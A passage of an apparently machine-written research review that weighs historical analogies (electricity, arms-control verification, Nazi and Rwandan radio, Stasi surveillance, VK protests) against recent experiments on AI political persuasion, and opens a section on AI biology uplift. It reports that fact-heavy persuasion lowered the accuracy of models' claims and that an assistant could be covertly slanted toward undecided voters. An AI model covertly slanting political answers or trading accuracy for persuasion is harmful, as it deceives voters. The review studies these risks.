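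Electricity also strengthened armies by making mass production easier, which helped win wars. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was making 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War.

These effects took decades to appear. Inventors introduced industrial dynamos in the 1870s, but American manufacturing did not gain the full benefit until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

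Ding and Dafoe dispute other scholars' claim that commercial technologies spread quickly and so narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. They argue that an army can buy electrical equipment without being able to use it widely. Before the First World War, the Russian army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off imported parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from Russian radio messages and captured 100,000 men.

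Ding and Dafoe tested whether Russia was simply behind in everything by looking at submarines, which were new and disruptive but had few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign models. This supports the idea that electricity demanded a broader industrial base, but the comparison covers only two countries, and Russian submarines depended on German engines. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case cannot support a general law.

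Downloading an open-weight AI model is like buying a dynamo. A poor country could have a model only months behind the leading ones and still lack the engineers, data and secure networks to use it across its armed forces.

Ding and Dafoe also calculated that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until about the 2050s. Language models are already used to help identify targets, but early use is a poor guide to how soon a technology will transform an army. The Royal Navy equipped ships with radio in 1900 and still had only a patchy network in 1914. Better reasons to expect a shorter wait are that software can run on computers armies already own and that, according to evidence Ding and Dafoe cite, the lag has shortened with newer general-purpose technologies.

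Electricity centralised command without reducing the need for people. One officer could fire all of a ship's guns at once, and officials on land could give orders to captains at sea. But people had to maintain the equipment. The British army's corps of electrical and mechanical engineers, founded in 1942, had 158,000 members by May 1945.

### Telling military from civilian use

Nuclear technology is subject to intrusive inspections, while efforts to limit hacking tools and modern drones have produced no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

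States need more inspection to detect treaty violations when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, each inspection may reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone, because inspections limited enough to protect those secrets would be too limited to detect cheating.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
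| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with various means of checking | Warships and aircraft: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones after 2006 and cyber weapons: no treaties |

A technology can move between these groups. An attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept missiles in underground silos and used larger rockets for space, so American intelligence could tell the two apart without inspections. Satellite technology moved in the opposite direction, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

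Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because an inspector would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and neither armies nor companies would want to reveal them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict what others do with AI than who may have it, although violations would then become known only after the harm was done.

Their study covers 24 technologies, which is unusually thorough for this kind of history, and most of the cases fit the theory. But they judged the cases themselves, and they left out technologies, such as electricity, whose only military use is to improve weapons. States have less to gain from limiting such technologies, so the absence of treaties is weak evidence that treaties are impossible. AI inside a targeting or logistics system is more like electricity than a drone, so their prediction about AI extrapolates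 from unlike cases.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the same two variables to general-purpose AI in more detail. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, looks separately at a model's inputs, its capabilities, the products built on it and how organisations deploy it. Civilian and military uses overlap in all four. A customer-service model can be adapted to analyse intelligence, and a medical-diagnosis model could be adapted for battlefield triage. Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling the uses apart, but a computer that models the climate can also simulate a war, so inspectors might be able to count the chips in a building without knowing what they were calculating.

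### What an analogy can establish

A historical case can prove that something is possible. The East India Company proves that a private firm can acquire an army, and Biopreparat proves that a large project can stay secret for years. Cases can also reveal a mechanism, such as Russia's shortage of electrical engineers, that researchers can then look for in AI. Researchers cannot use these cases to estimate probabilities, because there are only a handful of them and people remember the ones that turned out to matter. A fair sample would include all the technologies that seemed about to change the balance of power and then did not.

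The history of nuclear weapons can also support opposite conclusions about how long a lead lasts. The American monopoly ended after four years, which suggests that leads are short, but more than 180 countries still have no bomb eighty years after Hiroshima, which suggests that they can last for generations. Which fact matters more depends on whether the threat comes from one state or from a small group of them.

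Above all, the earlier technologies were expensive to copy. A rival had to cast its own cannon, train its own sepoys, enrich its own uranium or educate its own engineers. Model weights are cheap to copy, which should make AI spread faster than any of these technologies, although a rival still needs chips, data and skilled staff. None of the earlier technologies could make decisions in place of soldiers or officials, so history offers little guidance on what happens if AI does, which is the most worrying part of the theory.

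| Case | People needed | Bottleneck | First holder's lead | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder in Europe | More soldiers, taxpayers and officials than before | Mainly money | Short, because rivals copied | Rival states; in some countries, legislatures that controlled taxes |
| East India Company's army | About 200,000 soldiers by the early 1800s | Tax revenue and credit | No lasting lead in weapons; about a century of rule | Parliament; the rebellion of 1857 |
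| Nuclear weapons | 130,000 at the peak to build; very few to use | Fissile material | Four years as a monopoly; still only nine states | Soviet weapons, then treaties and inspections |
| Biopreparat | Tens of thousands | Hands-on skill and organisation | No clear advantage over other states | Exposure by defectors; the Soviet collapse |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological work | A small team within a large cult | Hands-on skill and organisation | None, because the effort failed | Its own failures, then the police |
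| Electricity | More engineers and technicians | An electrical industry and its skilled workers | Decades over countries with weak industries | Other industrial states |
| General-purpose AI | Many to make chips and train models; few to run a copy. How many soldiers and officials it can replace is unknown | Advanced chips, though they do not stop the copying of weights; data and skilled staff | Roughly 4 to 8 months over open-weight models on general tests; unmeasured for most military uses, and possibly longer if AI speeds up its own development | Undecided. Candidates include rival models, law, control of chips and models trained to refuse |

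## Statistical studies of radio, social media and secret police

Because a single country contains hundreds of towns and villages, researchers can estimate a radio station's effect by comparing the places it reached with those it did not. Economists have used such comparisons to study radio in Nazi Germany and Rwanda, the secret police in East Germany and a social network in Russia. These studies measure how propaganda, surveillance and new ways of organising affected millions of people outside a laboratory, although none of them involve AI.

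### How a natural experiment works

A party's supporters were more likely to tune in to its broadcasts, so comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading. An ideal experiment would hand out radios by lottery, but a natural experiment can use hills instead. Two villages may be equally poor and equally far from a transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. The villagers did not choose their reception, so it should be unrelated to their existing politics.

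Suppose a party controlled the only station in a region, and researchers found the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Villages with a clear signal | Villages behind a hill |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who listen | 50% | 10% |
| Adults who vote for the party | 34% | 30% |

A clear signal raised listening by 40 percentage points and the party's vote by 4 points. Dividing 4 by 40 gives the effect of listening itself, about one extra vote for every ten extra listeners. Economists call the hill an instrument because it changed people's exposure to the radio without otherwise affecting how they voted.

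The instrument has to change exposure substantially. If the two groups of villages differed by only 2 percentage points in listening, the same division would give two extra votes for each extra listener, which is impossible. The gap in votes would have to come from chance or from some other difference between the villages. Even a strong instrument can mislead if it affects votes in other ways. A hill that blocked the signal might also have kept out roads, newspapers and visiting speakers. Researchers can compare villages of similar altitude and remoteness, but they cannot prove that nothing else differed.

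The method also misses effects that reach both groups. If listeners tell people in the next valley what they heard, votes rise there too and the gap between the groups shrinks.

### German radio under two governments

In the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler destroyed, the state supervised radio and governments used it to broadcast political news favourable to themselves. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* that during the democratic period, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with better access to radio.

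Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and pro-Nazi broadcasts filled the campaign for the last competitive election, on 5 March. Within those five weeks, access to radio went from hurting the Nazis to helping them. This reversal is the study's best evidence that radio itself affected the vote. Places with good reception may have been richer or more urban than others, but those differences did not change in a few months, so they cannot easily explain the reversal.

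However, a difference between areas that appeared in February 1933 could explain this result. The Nazis had also gained control of much of the police, and they arrested Communists and sent armed men to break up their opponents' meetings. If this intimidation was worse near the big cities, where radio reception was usually good, some of the apparent effect of radio would be due to the intimidation.

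Favourable radio news did not save the Weimar Republic. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while their opponents controlled the radio. In 1932 the government tightened state control of the stations, so Hitler inherited a centralised system. Governments that centralise AI development to keep it out of dangerous hands would run the same risk, since their successors would inherit control of it.

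Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places where it had been weak.

### Radio and the killing in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station run by Hutu extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Rwanda is very hilly, so reception varied widely between nearby villages. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared RTLM's signal coverage in each village with the number of people later prosecuted there for taking part in the violence.

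Yanagizawa-Drott attributes roughly 10% of the overall violence to the station, or about 51,000 perpetrators, including militia members and ordinary civilians. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception, since people who never heard a broadcast could still join a militia formed nearby. This indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

An estimate of 10% is large for one station, but smaller than RTLM's reputation might suggest. Straus writes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that the genocide has become a textbook case of hate speech leading to mass killing, and that an international tribunal convicted two radio journalists of inciting it. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90% of the violence would have happened without the station. Army officers, local officials and militia leaders organised much of the killing in person.

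Gordon Danning doubts even the 10% figure. His article in the journal *Civil Wars*, which he introduces in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, questions whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not whether they listened to it. Danning argues that researchers cannot infer listening from reception unless they know a population's listening habits in detail.

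FIRE campaigns for free speech, so it has an interest in showing that hateful broadcasts do little harm, but the objection is reasonable. It matters more if reception had little effect on listening. In the invented example above, half the adults with a clear signal never listened, and the method still worked because many more people listened there than behind the hill. If reception in Rwanda hardly changed how many people heard RTLM, the extra violence in villages with a signal must have had another cause. The hills are the most obvious candidate, because they also affect how easily militias can travel.

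The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure of violence. A village where the killers left few witnesses might later produce few prosecutions.

### What human surveillance cost East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was East Germany's secret police. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that looked after its files. The country had 16 million people, so there was one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants, and one employee or collaborator for every 57.

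Historians dispute the number of informers. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that earlier estimates had put it at 174,000, and critics suspect that the higher figure counts some people twice. Some registered informers never reported anything. With the lower figure, the ratio changes only slightly, to one in 60. To watch its population as closely, the United States would have needed about 1.9 million full-time staff and 4 million informers.

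The Stasi had to recruit these people, pay or pressure them, and then read what they wrote, and it left more than 100 kilometres of files. AI could do this work more cheaply. The Stasi still could not save the regime. It was near its largest size in October 1989, when tens of thousands of people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not open fire.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi surveillance affected the people who lived under it. They compared counties on either side of the borders between the Stasi's administrative regions. These neighboring counties were often alike, but one might have had many more informers because its regional office recruited more. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would not have worked, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that already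 distrusted the government. The economists also used an instrumental variable based on how the Stasi ran its administration.

After German reunification in 1990, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version of the research, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), linked a higher density of spies to fewer patents and greater population loss through the 1990s and 2000s.

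The main weakness is that other things may also have differed across the same borders. A regional government that spied more on its people may also have managed its schools or factories differently. The loss of population also makes the results harder to interpret. If the most ambitious and trusting people moved away, average trust and income would fall in the places they left, even if surveillance had changed nobody's character.

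Lichter and colleagues measured the harm to society but not the benefit to the government, so their results cannot show whether more informers prevented more protests. A government may accept a poorer and more suspicious population to stay in power, and people who distrust their neighbours may find it harder to organise against it.

### A social network and the Russian protests

In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary election set off protests. VK, the country's dominant social network, was five years old and still controlled by its founder, Pavel Durov. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova asked whether VK had helped people to protest.

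The economists based their instrument on the network's early history. Durov had studied at St Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were fellow students, who brought in friends from their home towns. A town that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more early VK users. The economists also controlled for how many students each town sent several years earlier or later, because a town that always sent many students might be unusual in other ways.

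Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The 4.6-point rise is large, since protests took place in about 13% of the 625 cities in the sample. Comparing cities directly, without the instrument, gives a rise of only about 0.7 points.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK made it easier for people who were already angry to organise. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which fits this explanation, because a network is more useful for planning a demonstration if everyone is on it. VK did not seem to work by turning people against the government, which had more support where more people used the network.

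Three years after publication, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in their *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates. The error affected the cities' distances from Moscow and St Petersburg, which the analysis took into account. With correct distances, the instrument barely predicted exposure. Its F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, fell from 10.97 to about 0.7, while economists usually want at least 10.

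The estimate of VK's effect on protest is the effect of Durov's fellow students on protest divided by their effect on VK use. In the corrected figures, the first number remained about 0.06, but the second fell from 0.13 to 0.03, which made the instrument weak. The estimate rose to about 2, which would mean that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by about 20 percentage points. But the margin of error was so wide that the data were consistent with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

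Enikolopov and colleagues blame the almost perfect correlation between the distances to Moscow and to St Petersburg, which makes it hard to control for both at once. When they used only one distance, or the average of the two, the F-statistic returned to between 8 and 12. They prefer to use driving distances instead, because students at the time were more likely to travel by road than by air. With this change the instrument is slightly stronger than in the original paper, and they report that their conclusions still hold.

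Alternatively, cities closer to St Petersburg than to Moscow may have sent the university more students and also taken up VK sooner for unrelated reasons. If so, the analysis should include the distances to both St Petersburg and Moscow, since neither alone shows which is closer, and the weak result is the one to believe. The number of Durov's fellow students from a city still predicts protest after the correction, so something about those cities mattered, but it is now less certain that it was VK. The estimate of 4.6 points deserves much less confidence than the original paper gave it.

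### Control, beliefs and rivals

The German study gives the clearest evidence that the effect of a medium depends on who controls it, because the same transmitters first hurt the Nazis and then helped them. Control of VK also changed. In December 2011 Durov publicly refused the Russian security service's request to block opposition groups, and in 2014 he left the company, saying that allies of President Putin had taken it over. Protesters in Russia could therefore use VK only as long as its owner was willing to resist the state. An AI company that a government depends on for a good model may be in a stronger position than Durov was, but it may also have more to lose by refusing its requests.

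People's existing beliefs limited how far propaganda could persuade them. Nazi radio backfired on some audiences, and VK seems to have helped people who were already angry to act without making others angry. This suggests that propaganda is better at mobilizing people who are already sympathetic than at converting opponents, but the evidence comes mostly from two studies, one of which is now in doubt.

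It also mattered whether opponents could use the same channel. A government could keep its opponents off the radio in the 1930s because it controlled the few transmitters. Anyone could open a VK account, so the network was useful to protesters as well as the government. Open-weight AI models resemble VK in this respect, while closed models and government data are more like the radio.

Like historians of weapons, economists tend to study famous cases, and journals have more interest in papers that find an effect.

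### Why the results do not carry over to AI

A radio broadcast costs the same however many people listen, but everyone hears the same words. Party workers going door to door can answer questions and change the subject, though they must be paid for every hour. AI can hold a separate conversation with each person for a small fraction of that wage. It could look for arguments that suit each listener's existing beliefs, and so avoid some of the backlash that Nazi broadcasts provoked.

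A chatbot's owner, unlike a radio broadcaster, can also keep what people type, including complaints they would never make in public. A single AI service could both collect such remarks and spread propaganda, while the Stasi needed informers to hear them and left propaganda to another department.

Other differences may make AI less effective. People can argue with a chatbot or ask a rival one for a second opinion. Listeners to a broadcast also know what their neighbours are hearing. In a 2009 draft of *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott modelled RTLM as a public signal about the value of joining the violence. Such a signal can persuade people to act because they expect others to act too. A private chat doesn't create that expectation, so it might change a person's opinion without leading them to act.

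Automated surveillance may also damage trust in a different way. East Germans had reason to suspect their friends and colleagues, because some of them were informers. People whose telephone company passes their messages to an AI model have less reason to suspect their friends, but they may be more afraid of what they say on the telephone. They might trust one another more than people did under the Stasi but be even more afraid to speak.

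Applying a number from one of these studies, such as RTLM's 10%, to AI would therefore be a mistake. That figure describes one station during a genocide that the authorities had organised, and it would not predict even the effect of radio in a peaceful country with a free press. The studies also compare places that had a technology with places that did not. If nearly everyone has access to some AI model, that comparison is no longer possible, and the important difference becomes whose model people use and what its owner knows about them. Experiments with chatbots measure persuasion by AI directly, and research on face recognition and protest in China directly measures the effects of automated surveillance.

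## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

Researchers who study chatbots can randomly assign who hears a message, whereas the radio studies relied on differences in reception caused by hills. Since 2025 they have run such experiments on tens of thousands of people. The results show how talking to an AI model about politics affects people, but the balance of power depends just as much on how many people would have such conversations and whose model they would use.

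### How the experiments work

A participant first rates a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Software then randomly assigns the person to talk with an AI model, talk with a human persuader, read a fixed text or join a control group that sees nothing persuasive. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the AI and control groups both start at an average of 50, and the AI group ends at 61 and the control group at 51, the AI's effect is 10 percentage points.

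An average shift of 10 points on this scale can come from many people each moving a little, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. In experiments that measure the share of people who support a policy, a 10-point effect means ten more supporters in every hundred people.

Experiments with models from before 2025 mostly tested single messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of that work, cites a finding that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor having an exchange with the reader worked clearly better than a generic message. Larger experiments with newer models have since contradicted the result about exchanges.

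### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive when GPT-4.5 did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the change in their views.

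Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. A company that trained a model for persuasion and kept it private could therefore gain more persuasive power than a rival with a far bigger computing budget.

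The same kind of training also worked on a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the predictor chose one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. The predictor ran on a closed model, so OpenAI could have stopped this project by closing an account, but someone could presumably train an open-weight model as the predictor instead.

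Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models eight different sets of instructions, based on theories of persuasion such as storytelling and appeals to moral values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence were the most effective, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

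Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against the fear that AI will succeed where radio failed by finding the right argument for each listener. But the models were given only the person's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine details such as age and party, which is far less than an assistant would have after years of conversations with someone.

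Telling a model to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, this instruction reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 points to 13, though it slightly increased the effect of models from three other companies.

### Voters choosing between candidates

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a presidential candidate. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's opinions of candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on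 a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that chatbots shifted opinions in the United States by nearly 4 points, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. The chatbots were particularly effective with people who favoured the other candidate. Radio propaganda in Nazi Germany, by contrast, backfired with some of its least sympathetic listeners.

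Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reported that the chatbots outperformed advertising. But Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from earlier experiments on other people, so the comparison is indirect. Their participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia pointed out. People might resist less if they didn't know this.

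### AI against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled, motivated human persuaders. The humans were world debating champions, professional canvassers and the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or to one of six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

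| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI, and no individual persuader did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

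The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from its speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers had also stopped everyone from pasting text, to keep the humans from using AI, so a campaign worker who could paste prepared answers would be faster than these debaters.

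Length may also explain why AI has become more persuasive than campaign advertising. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos made to change people's minds. A year later, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 19,145 people. The models raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points, compared with 14 for a video of up to a minute. But the older chatbots typically wrote under 300 words in a conversation and the newer ones over 600. The newer models were also better, so the two studies cannot separate the effects of length and model quality.

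Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21 pence. This is some evidence that a private chat can change behaviour as well as opinions, although giving away a few pence takes less commitment than joining a protest or a militia.

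Both effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no more generous than other participants. A political campaign would therefore gain little from conversations held ten months before an election.

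### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to assess 466,769 claims the models made, checking its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When they told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment. Choosing replies with the predictor made two open-weight Llama models, one small and one large, more persuasive but slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

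The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones and make false claims instead.

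If so, better models could weaken the trade-off. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants thought the persuader had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

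A persuasive model can be accurate and still biased, because it can present only the true facts that favour one side. Fact-checkers would find nothing wrong with any single answer. Errors can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Vargiu and Nai warn that even models instructed to be truthful may spread "uneven inaccuracies" because their knowledge varies by subject.

### From one conversation to an electorate

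Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of voters and persuades 5% of them to switch to the campaign's candidate. The candidate's share of the whole electorate would rise by 0.1 points (5% of 2%). In an electorate of 10 million, the chatbot would talk to 200,000 people and win 10,000 votes. If those votes all came from a single rival, the gap between the two candidates would change by 0.2 points.

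That could decide a very close race, but it is far smaller than the headline effect. It may also overstate the chatbot's influence, since a 5-point change in attitudes could produce fewer than 5 extra votes per hundred people.

Chen and colleagues stress that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. They estimated in 2025 that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, the 10,000 votes would cost $480,000 to $740,000 with a chatbot and $1 million with traditional methods. They also found that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand. Today's more persuasive models should have lowered the cost per vote, but campaigns still have to get people to reply to them.

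The experiments avoid this difficulty by paying people to take part. Participants in the 2025 UK study could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests that many were interested. However, they had already volunteered for a survey and set aside the time. People who ignore political messages may also react differently from these participants when they do read one.

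Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reported the group's figures that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000, or about 1%, responded. Even if the conversations had raised Taylor's support among those who replied by 5 percentage points, they would have won her about 500 votes. Taylor won easily, but the number of replies doesn't show how anyone voted.

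Campaigns can look for better ways to start conversations, and covert operators already use AI to talk with the public. A company whose assistant people open every day doesn't need to look for ways to start conversations, because users start them. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections. The table repeats the multiplication for assistants of different reach, using invented effects.

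| Who does the persuading | Voters reached | Effect on them | Effect on the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign's chatbot | 2% | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| Two rival campaigns' chatbots | 2% each | 5 points in opposite directions | None |
| An assistant with a mild slant | 12% | 1 point | 0.12 points |
| An assistant with a strong slant | 12% | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| An assistant with a mild slant that half of voters consult | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
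| An assistant with a strong slant that half of voters consult | 50% | 5 points | 2.5 points |

The lower rows describe a more concentrated market than today's. The surveys count people who use any chatbot, so if three companies shared a 12% audience equally, each would reach only 4%. A 5-point effect is also probably too high for an assistant that only occasionally slants its answers, because the large effects come from long conversations in which the model argues for one position throughout.

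Even if a persuasion effect fades within months, a slanted AI assistant could renew it in later conversations. Someone who asks the assistant about prices in March, immigration in June and the candidates in October would receive three slanted answers, the last just before voting.

### Experiments on biased assistants

Researchers have tested slanted assistants less thoroughly than chatbots that argue openly. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) included an early experiment on how well a voice assistant like Alexa or Siri could persuade 1,138 American voters. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) used imitations of a search engine, Twitter and Alexa, and concluded that repeated exposure to similarly biased content causes increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. If that holds for ordinary use over months, the calculation above understates what a slanted assistant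 could do, but showing people several biased items in one experiment is a weak test of months of use.

A chatbot can have a political slant that nobody intended. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Potter and colleagues (2024) and Yousefi and Madsen (2026) as evidence that everyday conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views. This can happen without anyone running a campaign, and the company may not know in which direction its product shifts views.

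Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. A warning about bias seems to work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this by telling some Americans that their AI might have picked up a progressive or conservative slant, before ChatGPT tried to correct a belief about economics. People who thought the model was biased were harder to persuade.

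This limits the power of a company whose slant becomes public. It also gives politicians a reason to accuse an honest assistant of bias, since the accusation could make their supporters less likely to accept accurate corrections from it.

### Who gains from persuasive AI

If every campaign can buy a persuasive chatbot, the chatbots' effects partly cancel out, as those of radio and television advertisements do. Small groups may gain most, because a charity that could never pay canvassers £140 an hour, as the researchers did, can afford an AI model. The open-weight result also suggests this, because a group that a developer had banned could train its own persuasive model. A rich campaign would still reach more people, as it does now.

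Only the default assistant's developer, or a state with enough authority over the developer to demand a change, can change what the assistant tells everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides in a contest had equal access to the best models, the companies that build the models could decide which positions they will argue for. At present the companies seem to use this power sparingly. In the first of the 2026 benchmarking experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models argued for their assigned position in every conversation. But the researchers tested only two policies, and a developer could make its model refuse one side's requests while serving the other's.

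A government in office could press a developer to do this, but the opposition could not. The government might threaten to withdraw a contract or licence, or might only need to let the company know what it wanted. This would give an incumbent an advantage similar to the one German governments had from state radio, although voters today could switch to another assistant.

Users would switch assistants over a political slant only if they noticed it. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed when changes to its instructions altered its replies. Outsiders can also put the same questions to several assistants and compare the answers. These tests work best when everyone gets the same slant. A developer could slant the answers only for undecided voters in a few districts, and a tester who did not resemble those voters would see nothing unusual.

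## Experiments and tests on AI help with biology

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, such as written questions, planning exercises and ordinary laboratory tasks. They then have to judge how far the results apply to a real attack. Researchers can measure political persuasion directly, because changing a volunteer's mind about a policy does little harm.

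### From a written test to a weapon

Substitutes closer to real misuse cost more to study, so there is less evidence from them.

| Evidence | What participants do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written test | Answer questions about laboratory problems | Planning and hands-on work |
| Planning exercise | Write a plan, which experts grade | Whether anyone could carry it out |
| Laboratory trial | Perform harmless tasks with real equipment | Setting up a laboratory in secret and completing a whole project |
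| Inference to a real weapon | Nothing; analysts reason from the evidence above | Any direct observation |

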